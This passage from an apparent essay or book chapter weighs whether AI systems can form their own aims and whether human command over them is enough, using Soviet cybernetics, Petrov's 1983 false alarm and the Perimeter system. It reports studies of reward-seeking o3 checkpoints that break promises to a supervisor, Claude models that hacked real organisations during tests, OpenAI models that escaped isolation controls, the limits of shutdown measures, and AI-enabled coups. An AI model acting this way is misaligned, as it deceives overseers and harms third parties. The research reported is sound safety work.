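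Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, looked for something closer to an aim than a habit of agreeing with hints. They call a model reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores it. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act identically whenever the grader rewards what the users want.

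Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how they separated the two:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
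3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared whose preference each copy followed.

The documents described only what the parties wanted, so the model had no AI behaviour to imitate. The researchers needed two opposed parties because earlier tests with one had failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that a fictional European law required, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

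They then applied it to checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The most striking test examined honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows the share of runs in which it broke the promise.

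| Checkpoint | After documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | After documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the higher rate before it saw any documents, so the researchers did not create its dishonesty. They nearly eliminated that dishonesty by changing what the model believed about the grader. The model then mostly kept its promise, even though the fictional leadership wanted the task finished, so its honesty also depended on these beliefs.

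OpenAI chose the rewards and the researchers supplied the beliefs, but nobody told the model to put the grader before its developers. This is the best evidence here that a machine can acquire an aim that nobody gave it. Højmark and colleagues caution that their claims cover only the kinds of task they tested, and that an unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured one party.

The effect may not be general, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any training with rewards will produce a reward-seeker.

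One explanation may be the variety of the training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Running to the right is rewarded only in levels with a coin at the right-hand end, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in every task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate after sufficiently varied training. If this holds for large models, it is a problem for developers, because they usually add variety to get rid of narrow shortcuts like the one in the coin game.

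### Four break-ins

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns behaviour outside a planned experiment. Anthropic was testing the hacking ability of its Claude models with exercises built by an outside company. In a common kind of exercise, the models had to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and in four cases they broke into the systems of real organisations. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had deliberately left off the safeguards against hacking that its released models carry.

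To find out how common this was, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other case as serious. A developer that uses its own model to check its models needs outside review, and Anthropic agreed to give the evaluation group METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their task recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had already named two underlying problems, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

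A defender of the tool view could fairly answer that these machines did what people told them. People gave them the goal of retrieving the information and also told them something false about where they were. The incidents fit Wiener's 1960 warning better than the idea of a machine with its own aims, because the models pursued a human purpose without the limits people had taken for granted.

Yet nobody told the models to explain away the evidence, and not all of them kept doing so. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic as saying that, in the first three cases, only the most recent model recognised that its target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Still, if models with similar instructions behave differently, their training is probably at least part of the cause.

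### Aims that last for one task

The argument about self-preservation applies to machines that pursue a goal over a long time and through changing circumstances. The o3 experiment and the break-ins each involved conduct within a single task, so they are not evidence of such long-term pursuit. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a classic reward-seeker pursues a high reward on the current episode, or task. Such a model might tamper with the scoring, but it would have little reason to gather resources for next year. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also from Redwood Research, describes the misalignment of current systems as "still somewhat incoherent", although it increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and tests.

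The o3 results leave open the more worrying possibility that a model wants the grader's approval as a means, for instance to keep its developers from modifying it, rather than for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues write that their definition does not distinguish the two motives. A model that wanted approval as a means would have some further aim that it expected to outlast its training, which Omohundro's argument requires. Nobody can tell from the broken promises which motive the late checkpoint had, or whether either description fits it well.

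### "People chose the training"

Kolman's claim that a machine's purposes come from its designer suited the machines he knew, whose programs people had written line by line, but nobody wrote the late o3 checkpoint's tendency to follow its grader. The best defense of the tool view is that people still chose the tasks and the grader and decided when to stop training. On this view, if a grader rewards finishing a task by any means, the person or company that set it up that way should answer for the result.

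OpenAI has evidence that such choices can work well. Its researchers added a small amount of training in beneficial traits to a model's ordinary training. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests for deception and harmful advice. This happened even when the added training came from a single domain. Developers who can improve a model this broadly with so little training have a large influence on its character.

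But the same result weakens the reply, because if training in one domain changes untrained behaviour in others, harmful training can presumably spread in the same way. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that removing a bad trait can be much harder than choosing better data. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had picked up unwanted traits after training on example answers from another model, its teacher. These traits included confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove these two traits, but replacing the teacher's answers to the same prompts with another model's did. The researchers could not identify which examples, or which features of them, carried the traits that survived filtering.

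Animal breeders are in a similar position. Soubki and colleagues quote Darwin's observation that a person who selects for one peculiarity will almost certainly "modify unintentionally other parts of the structure". A breeder who selects dogs for speed is responsible if the litter is nervous, even though he did not choose that trait and may not have foreseen it. The comparison supports the tool view's claim about responsibility, but not its claim about control.

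Part of the remaining dispute is about the meaning of "aim". Kolmogorov, who defined thinking by function, could have called the late checkpoint's pursuit of approval an aim, because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about how to get approval. Andryushchenko could have rejected the word because nothing is at stake for the model in getting approval. No experiment will settle this disagreement, and people can use the word either way without being wrong about any machine.

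The other part of the disagreement is over prediction. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in could mean that everything a machine does is caused by what people did to it, which is true of o3. It could also mean that people who know what they put in will know what to expect, which is false of o3. OpenAI had the training data, the grader and the model, but its researchers still had to write thousands of fictional documents to find out whom the model would side with. Samuel had allowed for this in his exception for neural nets. He predicted that their behaviour would be hard to foresee, but did not suggest that they would have a will.

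## Whether keeping people in command is enough

Even a machine with no will, like the kind Arthur Samuel described, needs someone to decide what it is for and when to stop it. Most people who worry about dangerous machines therefore want humans in command, but they disagree about where the danger comes from.

Soviet officials thought the danger of computers lay in who owned them. If a computer harmed workers under capitalism, they blamed the capitalist, and they expected a computer owned by a socialist state to be safe. Much of the Western work on AI safety is about dangers in the system itself, and whether its overseers, whoever they are, could notice and correct a fault. Critics of both views worry about the overseers, because a machine that people can fully control gives its controllers power over everyone else. Wiener feared this in 1947, and Ilyenkov saw it in the Soviet state.

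Soviet nuclear forces put these views to a test. The state owned every part of them, their designers had to decide how much control to leave to people, and the forces gave a few leaders enormous power.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a secret command centre near Moscow when a computer that analysed satellite data reported a missile launch in the United States. It soon reported four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun. After about five minutes he reported a malfunction.

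He was right. RFE/RL explains that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed.

Petrov gave several reasons over the years. According to Physics Today, the main one was that an American attack would have begun with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, though this was weak evidence at first because the radar could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later. WGBH (2017) reports that he always insisted he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic, and that he had told himself he would not be the cause of a third world war.

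Petrov's reasoning was sounder than "gut feeling" suggests. Suppose that on a tense night the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a false alarm is the same. An alarm is then as likely to be real as false. But if only 1 real attack in 50 would start with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few, the chance that this alarm is real falls from 50 per cent to about 4. On a calm night, with an attack a hundred times less likely, it would be about 1 in 2,500. These numbers are invented, and Petrov had no way of knowing the true ones, but they show how much a count of five missiles could lower the chance that an alarm was real. The computer did not use that fact, because it was designed to detect launches, not to assess whether anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

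Petrov's case shows that a person can catch an error that a machine has missed, if he has information the machine lacks and is free to reject its conclusion. It is much weaker evidence of how often people will do so. An officer who dismissed every alarm without thinking would also have been right that night, but would have been useless in a real attack. Even if officers in Petrov's position passed on false alarms 95 per cent of the time, one in twenty would still have done what he did. It would take about 300 false alarms in a row, all handled correctly, to be reasonably confident that officers fail less than 1 per cent of the time, and nobody wants to risk that many.

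Petrov may also have been an unusual officer. He later told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders, while he had had a civilian education. It is also uncertain whether he prevented a war, because his superiors could still have doubted the warning if he had passed it on. A press account in the National Security Archive describes his case alongside an earlier American false alarm, which radar and satellite reports exposed. Checking a warning against other sensors is a more dependable safeguard than one man's hunch because it depends less on who is on shift.

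The incentives all favored passing the alarm on. Petrov was certain that if he had reported a strike, "nobody would have said a word against it". His superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over his paperwork. He thought the false alarm and the bugs investigators later found had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, from a general's memoirs.

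Social ownership did nothing to prevent any of this, because the filter would have failed in the same way whoever owned the satellite. The state also decided who could talk about the failure, so the people responsible could keep it quiet.

### Perimeter

At the time of Petrov's alarm, Soviet engineers were already working on a system to retaliate if an American strike killed the country's leaders. They called it Perimeter. It is often known in English as the Dead Hand, a nickname that the American journalist David Hoffman used as the title of his 2009 book. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, dates its entry into service to 1985. Put together with Hoffman's description, which The National Interest's *Meet "Dead Hand"* quotes, the sequence was roughly this:

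| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Fearing an attack, the leadership gives permission in advance | People |
| Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, from shaking ground, light and air pressure | Machine |
| The system checks whether all communications with the leadership are lost | Machine |
| If all these conditions hold, command rockets may be launched | Duty officers in a deep bunker |
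| The rockets broadcast launch codes, and the surviving missiles leave their silos, even if their crews are dead | Machine |

The designers had also considered replacing the officers with a computer that would make the final decision. The leadership reportedly rejected this version, and surviving accounts give little reason beyond an unwillingness to leave such a decision wholly to a machine. There was also a good technical case against it. Requiring several signs of an attack helps only if they don't all fail together, and a large earthquake could shake the seismic sensors and cut the cables at the same time. In the case of Petrov's satellite, an innocent event that nobody expected had got past a filter.

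The officers' purpose is less clear. If their orders were to launch whenever the conditions held, they were more a component of the system than a check on it. Valery Yarynich, who had worked on the system, told Hoffman that an officer might well refuse to launch, because destroying the other half of the world would serve no purpose. But an officer in the bunker would have had less information than Petrov, because with communications gone he could hardly have found out anything that the sensors had missed.

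Some of those who knew Perimeter defended it as a way to slow people down. A leader who gets a warning of incoming missiles has only minutes to decide whether to fire before they land. If he knows that retaliation is assured even after his death, he can switch Perimeter on and wait to see whether the warning is real. This is a reasonable argument for partial automation as a protection against the kind of false alarm Petrov faced, but it depends on the leader trusting the system and on the system not triggering a launch when the warning is false.

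Yarynich later came to doubt the whole arrangement. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), he thought keeping Perimeter secret was utter stupidity, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it. Russian Defense Policy quotes the retired general Viktor Yesin as saying that the system is still functioning and has even been improved.

Perimeter could also launch missiles without their crews. In an ordinary launch, many crews have to carry out the order, and some might refuse. The designers wanted to bypass the crews in case they were dead, but this meant the missiles could also launch if the crews were alive and refused.

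### Stopping a model

AI developers have an easier problem than the Soviet rocket forces did in one respect, because they can nearly always stop when in doubt. Halting a training run by mistake wastes time and money, whereas a mistaken launch could have killed millions of people. It therefore makes sense to automate the decision to stop, even for people who would never automate a launch.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to public release. The company's most advanced models now train without live internet access. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that people can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

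These are improvements on relying on somebody to notice. But the 35 seconds start only when the order is given, and somebody or something first has to recognise that an order is needed. In those 35 seconds, a thousand copies of a model that each took one action a second would take another 35,000 actions.

OpenAI had reasons to tighten its controls. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how, during internal cybersecurity tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access.

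OpenAI also wants to make safety cases, as other dangerous industries do. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats this as an aspiration and says such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. The Soviet military had the same difficulty with Petrov's satellite system, which was also new, although it was built to do only one thing.

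Having a government run the tests does not remove the problem either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise much like those behind Anthropic's four break-ins. This time the internet access was deliberate, as was the institute's normal practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers were civil servants with no product to sell, and they still misjudged what the model would do with the access they gave it.

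### What inspectors are allowed to tell

If the overseers can err, somebody should check them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The company considered it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe and pervasive misalignment it had missed, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they were misaligned in this way. So the argument rests more on the models being harmless than on people being able to stop them.

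In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason weakens as models improve. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

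The review was fairly light, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's next inspection went deeper and shows the difficulty better. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster.

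That may well be true, and publishing it might make the world less safe. But readers have to trust METR's judgement without seeing the evidence behind it, and METR depends on the company for access. METR at least had the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they mattered, while nobody outside the Soviet command could have reported what was being withheld about the satellite system.

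Outside inspection can also help before the inspector writes anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three. While collecting transcripts to give to METR, it came across another set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company had been unaware of it for about seven months.

### Obedient machines

If these methods succeed completely, developers will be able to build AI that does what its controllers want and stops when they tell it to. Most technical work on loss of control would count this as success. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, that such AI could also make it much easier to seize power.

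Like Agapov in 1950, they start from the fact that soldiers can refuse orders and machines might not. But they include the officials and engineers a coup also needs, and they apply the argument to any leader, including an elected head of state or the head of an AI company. They describe three ways a coup could happen. A leader might openly insist on AI that is loyal to him. Someone might secretly build such loyalty into systems that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and persuade.

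An illegal order is less likely to succeed when it needs more people to cooperate. If it needs 100 officers, and each is 95 per cent likely to obey, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6 per cent. If it needs only three, the chance is 86 per cent. These figures assume that officers decide independently, but real officers watch one another, and many armies have obeyed terrible orders. Copies of one AI model are far more alike than any officers, so a thousand of them may amount to a single judgement, which whoever trained the model has already influenced.

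No country has yet had a coup of this kind, so the argument is a forecast based on how past coups worked. It also assumes that AI will be able to do the work of soldiers and administrators, including physical work. Secret loyalties are the part of the argument that developers can already investigate, and Anthropic claims in its report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. But a developer is badly placed to give that assurance about its own leaders.

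The obvious remedy is to build AI that refuses to help with a coup. A model could refuse an order without trying to prevent anyone from switching it off or retraining it, just as a soldier can decline to fire on a crowd and still let his commander relieve him of duty. Refusing without resisting reduces the conflict with wanting AI that people can correct, though a machine that judges its controllers' orders might still judge wrongly.

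A determined leader can retrain a model that refuses orders until it obeys. The refusal helps only if retraining takes time, needs the agreement of several people, or is visible to somebody the leader does not control. No property of the model can replace these conditions. Purely technical work on alignment does not solve this problem, because it can make a system do what its controllers want without making the controllers any better.

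### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that requires neither a disobedient machine nor a tyrant. They argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if nobody decides to ignore them.

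A government funded by oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and one funded by a few AI companies might be in a similar position. The losses could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence the state, and the state would have less reason to resist.

The comparison has limits, since Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy. People who still have votes and capable AI advisers might also notice what was happening and change the law in time. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because firms and countries that kept slower, more expensive people in their decisions would lose out to competitors. Their argument is hard to test for now. A fall in workers' share of income would fit it, but also several other explanations.

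An off switch is of little use here, because even if each system obeyed its operator perfectly, each operator might have good reasons not to switch it off. In the same way, an official under OGAS might never have dared to change one figure in a calculated plan. Social ownership would help with part of the problem, because citizens who owned the AI companies would receive the income. But Soviet citizens nominally owned every factory and had very little say in what the factories made.

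### Which people

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, with four commitments:

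- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham said the AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

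The first commitment sums up the technical answer, but it leaves open whose wishes count when people want different things. Burnham's answer was that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. This is better than leaving it to unelected companies, and voters can remove a government that misuses its power, provided it still holds fair elections. But the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, whose governments could all sign a promise of human control and keep it exactly as written. The commitment on bad actors would not stop them, because each government would decide who the bad actors were.

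Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails altogether. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Like the Soviet argument from ownership, this makes safety depend on having the right people in charge. It has the same weakness, since even an able president can receive a false warning, and his successor will inherit whatever powers he has taken.

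The commitments on openness and independent checks do more to limit the people in command. They would also have helped in the Soviet case, where a satellite fault stayed secret for years. Their effect will depend on details the compact does not yet have, such as whether a developer or government can remove evidence from an inspector's report and whether inspectors may examine military systems.

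## Whether culture explains the difference

Governments that promise to keep humans in control of AI may mean different things, perhaps partly because their cultures differ. Soviet researchers mostly denied that machines could think, and those who called their work AI studied how to control large systems. American researchers were more willing to describe the mind as a kind of computer. In "Artificial Intelligence with a National Face" (2011), Slava Gerovitch traced much of this difference to everyday life in the two countries. He later revised the essay for *Cybernetics for the 21st Century* (Hui, 2024).

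### Choice and creativity

Gerovitch argues that American and Soviet AI researchers both looked for universal laws of thought but built what seemed normal at home into their models. Americans chose among brands, college courses and candidates for office. In the Soviet Union, ballots had one name on them, students took their courses in a fixed order, and shoppers usually had to go through a chain of friends and relatives to find a washing machine at all. Americans therefore came to see thinking as choosing well among given options, while Soviet intellectuals admired people who created an option nobody had offered them.

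Psychologists in the two countries did write in these terms. The American Jerome Bruner described forming a concept as a series of choices between alternative steps. Herbert Simon, co-author of the General Problem Solver, used the maze to describe human life as well as a program. Andrei Brushlinskii wrote in Moscow in 1979 that real thinking involves predicting a solution that is still unknown, so there is no need to choose among alternatives.

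Dmitry Pospelov and Veniamin Pushkin illustrated their objection to Simon's maze with a puzzle about making four equilateral triangles from six matches. A program that searches every flat arrangement will fail, however fast it is. The answer is a pyramid, which occurs only to somebody who stops assuming that the matches must lie on the table.

Gerovitch also sees Soviet life reflected in the work of Mikhail Tsetlin, the designer of the learning automaton. In 1958 Tsetlin and the mathematician Izrail Gelfand started a seminar on physiology, where they asked how the centres of the nervous system coordinate. If every centre were linked to every other, 1,000 centres would need 499,500 links. They proposed instead that each centre responds to all the others as part of its surroundings and acts to minimise its interaction with those surroundings. Gerovitch connects this "principle of least interaction"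 with the Soviet intellectual's wish to be left alone. His reading has some support in a 1965 lecture, where Tsetlin said that a prisoner's work costs more than a free man's because somebody else has to feed, clothe and watch the prisoner.

These parallels do not show that culture caused anything. Gerovitch's own account makes clear that the number of links was reason enough for Gelfand and Tsetlin to look for a simpler model. He ends by contrasting the American rat in a maze with a Soviet butterfly that flutters unpredictably to escape a predator. Yet Tsetlin drew on an experiment with rats in a T-shaped maze, and his automaton can only choose between given actions. Simon was less attached to fixed goals than the contrast suggests. The biographical chapter *Herbert Simon* quotes his remark that goals "do not guide the search so much as emerge from it".

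### Kirtchik's objection

Kirtchik agrees that ideas about thinking vary between cultures, but she warns that Gerovitch's explanation can mislead. She argues that Soviet writers contrasted creativity with mechanism, not with choice. When they called thought creative, they usually meant that it did more than calculate or repeat a pattern.

Gerovitch's reading implies that Soviet researchers should have been uneasy about any model built on given options, while Kirtchik's implies that they should have objected only when such a model was presented as a description of human thought. Pospelov's career fits Kirtchik's reading better. He rejected Simon's maze as an account of thinking, but he co-wrote a book full of automata that choose between fixed actions, and nobody claimed that those automata were thinking.

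However, Soviet scientists disagreed about what counted as mechanistic. Gerovitch (2003), in *Love-Hate for Man-Machine Metaphors in Soviet Physiology*, describes a dispute between followers of Ivan Pavlov, who compared the nervous system to a telephone switchboard, and cyberneticians, who compared the brain to a computer. Each side accused the other of being mechanistic and saw nothing mechanistic in its own comparison. So an author's opposition to mechanism is weak evidence of which models he would accept.

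Soviet intellectuals valued creativity privately, but the state also demanded it. Babintseva explains in *Rules of creative thinking* that the Party told its 1966 congress that automation would require a new kind of worker. Soviet educators and psychologists came to define creative thinking as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, much as American psychologists did at the time. The psychologist Lev Landa wrote rules for creative thinking but left them loose enough that pupils still had to think. In *Learning With Machines*, Babintseva finds that both countries regarded the mind as an economic resource that computers could help to exploit.

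In Babintseva's account, Pushkin also had a scientific reason for disliking the maze. He objected that Simon and Allen Newell had presented an earlier program, the Logic Theory Machine, as a model of the mind without doing proper experiments on people. He then filmed the eyes of chess players as they looked for a winning combination. They glanced back and forth between a few pieces, and he concluded that they were working out how the pieces were related instead of testing moves one at a time. The films do not rule out search, because a player who tests a move also looks at the pieces it affects. But a psychologist from any country could have asked for better experiments, so his objection need not reflect Soviet culture.

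Kirtchik's explanation relies more on the field's origins. Soviet AI grew out of control engineering, and its leaders hoped to help with an economy that was very hard to manage. They therefore asked how to coordinate a large system, while Americans more often asked how one person reasons. These origins also explain why the Soviet programme left out work such as Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning and the chess program Kaissa. Culture is a weaker explanation for these omissions, because the people who decided what counted as AI lived in the same society as those they left out.

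### People who do not fit

Andrei Kolmogorov is the best-known exception in Moscow. He accepted that people could in principle build a thinking being, but he is only a partial exception because he had a low opinion of existing programs.

The American exceptions are stronger. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI from the 1960s onwards. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) disputes the assumption that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information, and has a chapter on the role of the body in intelligent behaviour. Dreyfus argued that a good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and only then counts out moves. Pushkin had drawn a very similar conclusion from his films, although Dreyfus grew up in Indiana, where shops were plentiful. Dreyfus took many of his ideas from the European philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. One could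 call those ideas his culture, but ideas learned from books spread easily between countries.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes human judgement. He saw choice as central to being human, as Gerovitch would expect of an American, and used this view to argue that people should keep some work from computers even if computers could do it.

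John Searle's Chinese room is much the same argument as the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov's stadium story, even though Searle thought that understanding depends on the biology of the brain and most Soviet sceptics thought it depends on society.

These cases show that people in each culture could hold ideas associated with the other. Culture could still have influenced which ideas became dominant. Dreyfus criticized AI from outside the American laboratories, whereas the chairman of Moscow's council on AI denied that AI existed. But that difference could also be due to who controlled appointments and funding.

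### Ordinary politics and a friendly robot

Peters thinks the most significant thing about Soviet cybernetics may be how normal its history was. The press attacked it when the biologist Trofim Lysenko's followers had driven classical genetics out of Soviet biology and chemists were condemning Linus Pauling's resonance theory. Cybernetics rose with Khrushchev's reforms and came to serve the existing order under Brezhnev. Someone who knew what was happening in the rest of Soviet science could have guessed most of this without knowing what cybernetics was about. Peters also notes that Soviet leaders found feedback in their "socialist democracy", just as Western observers found it in liberal democracy.

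Soviet politics explains the timing of events very well. It explains less about what cyberneticians said, because Soviet geneticists lived through much the same politics and did not debate in the 1960s whether a machine can have aims.

Zaitsev's *Artificial Intelligence as a Culturological Problem* (2018) contrasts two attitudes to AI. The first is fear of an apocalypse, based on the assumption that machines will be superior to people. The second is the expectation that AI would help build a fairer world, which grew out of Soviet plans for an information society. His example is a children's story by Evgeny Veltistov about Electronic, a robot boy who lives among pupils at a school for future programmers. The robot values poetry only because it carries half a bit more information than ordinary speech, but he and the children get on well.

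One popular story and its film version are weak evidence about a whole culture. Soviet readers also had Dneprov's murderous crabs and Evald Ilyenkov's Black Box. A chapter on Soviet science fiction in *Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, has "the evil robot and the funny robot" in its title. Zaitsev's own comparisons weaken the contrast further, because they draw on two American writers. He calls Veltistov's story an interpretation of Isaac Asimov, and his example of a caring machine is the electric grandmother in a story by Ray Bradbury.

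*Imagining the thinking machine* (2021), drawing on articles in two magazines, finds that the myth of a machine able to simulate the whole human mind accompanied the rise of AI in the West from the 1950s to the early 1970s. But according to Gerovitch, Soviet newspapers and magazines also began to praise the computer as an all-powerful magical tool after the campaign against cybernetics ended.

Recent surveys do not show a neat division between hopeful and fearful civilisations either. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. Pew did not poll Russia, and feelings about products in 2025 would in any case be weak evidence of how engineers understood thought in 1965. Vladimir Lefebvre's survey of Soviet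 emigrants is closer in time, but its questions were about lying and punishment, not machines.

### Censorship, computers and money

Soviet authors chose their words carefully, putting "thinking machines" in quotation marks and often writing "heuristic programming" instead of "artificial intelligence". But CIA analysts who studied Soviet AI research concluded that official philosophy was not holding it back, and called such studies "rare and significant examples of intellectual freedom". Censorship better explains a different gap in the debate. Authors could hardly question in print whether the Party was fit to command a thinking machine, even though they could discuss whether such a machine was possible.

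The shortage of computers affected the style of Soviet work. Supervisors disliked programmers who used scarce machine time to satisfy their own curiosity, and people who cannot run programs tend to write theory. Kirtchik quotes a Soviet report on the 1975 international AI conference in Tbilisi, which criticised the American papers as utilitarian and lacking theoretical justification but acknowledged that they were effective. The shortage does not explain which theories Soviet researchers preferred. If anything, it should have favoured small, simple programs over Pospelov's elaborate descriptions of seaports.

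The state employed nearly every Soviet researcher, and that probably explains more of the difference than culture does. Germogen Pospelov had to persuade the leaders of the Academy of Sciences before AI could have a council, and the promise of better economic management was a reason officials could accept. Money also seems to have mattered more than freedom. Following the historian Loren Graham, Peters argues that Soviet science owed its health more to Stalin's generous funding than to the modest freedoms Khrushchev added.

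Military priorities may explain the American maze model of thinking better than they explain Soviet research. Babintseva notes that military funding was central to American research on computing and rule-based decisions, while Soviet work on creative thinking developed outside the military. Newell and Simon took some of their examples from operators in air-defence centres, whose work consisted largely of semi-automatic actions. Pushkin studied railway dispatchers, who often had no instructions to follow. The two groups may have disagreed about thinking partly because they had observed people doing different jobs.

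A researcher's employer and the work he studied seem to explain more than how he shopped. Elsewhere, Gerovitch makes a more modest claim, which the evidence supports much better. According to *History of cybernetics*, a page of summaries of his work, Soviet, American and French cybernetics used similar kinds of mathematical models and differed mainly in the political and cultural meanings people attached to them.

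### What alignment research takes for granted

Comparing the two traditions makes it easier to notice what present-day alignment research assumes. An assumption that Soviet researchers also made is unlikely to be uniquely American.

Much of this work concerns one machine choosing actions for one person. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot both score points according to what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it by watching. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear in a group of less capable AI agents that divide up the work, rather than in a single machine, so safety research should also cover how such agents interact. Tsetlin's circle had studied this kind of problem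 in the 1960s. In the later example of the village pumps, the gardens went dry even though every automaton reacted sensibly.

Assuming a single machine is a modelling choice. Borshchev and his colleagues also imagined a single machine in 1960, and so did Anatoly Dorodnitsyn when he compared a safe machine to a loyal dog. One machine with one master is the simplest case, and researchers anywhere might start with it.

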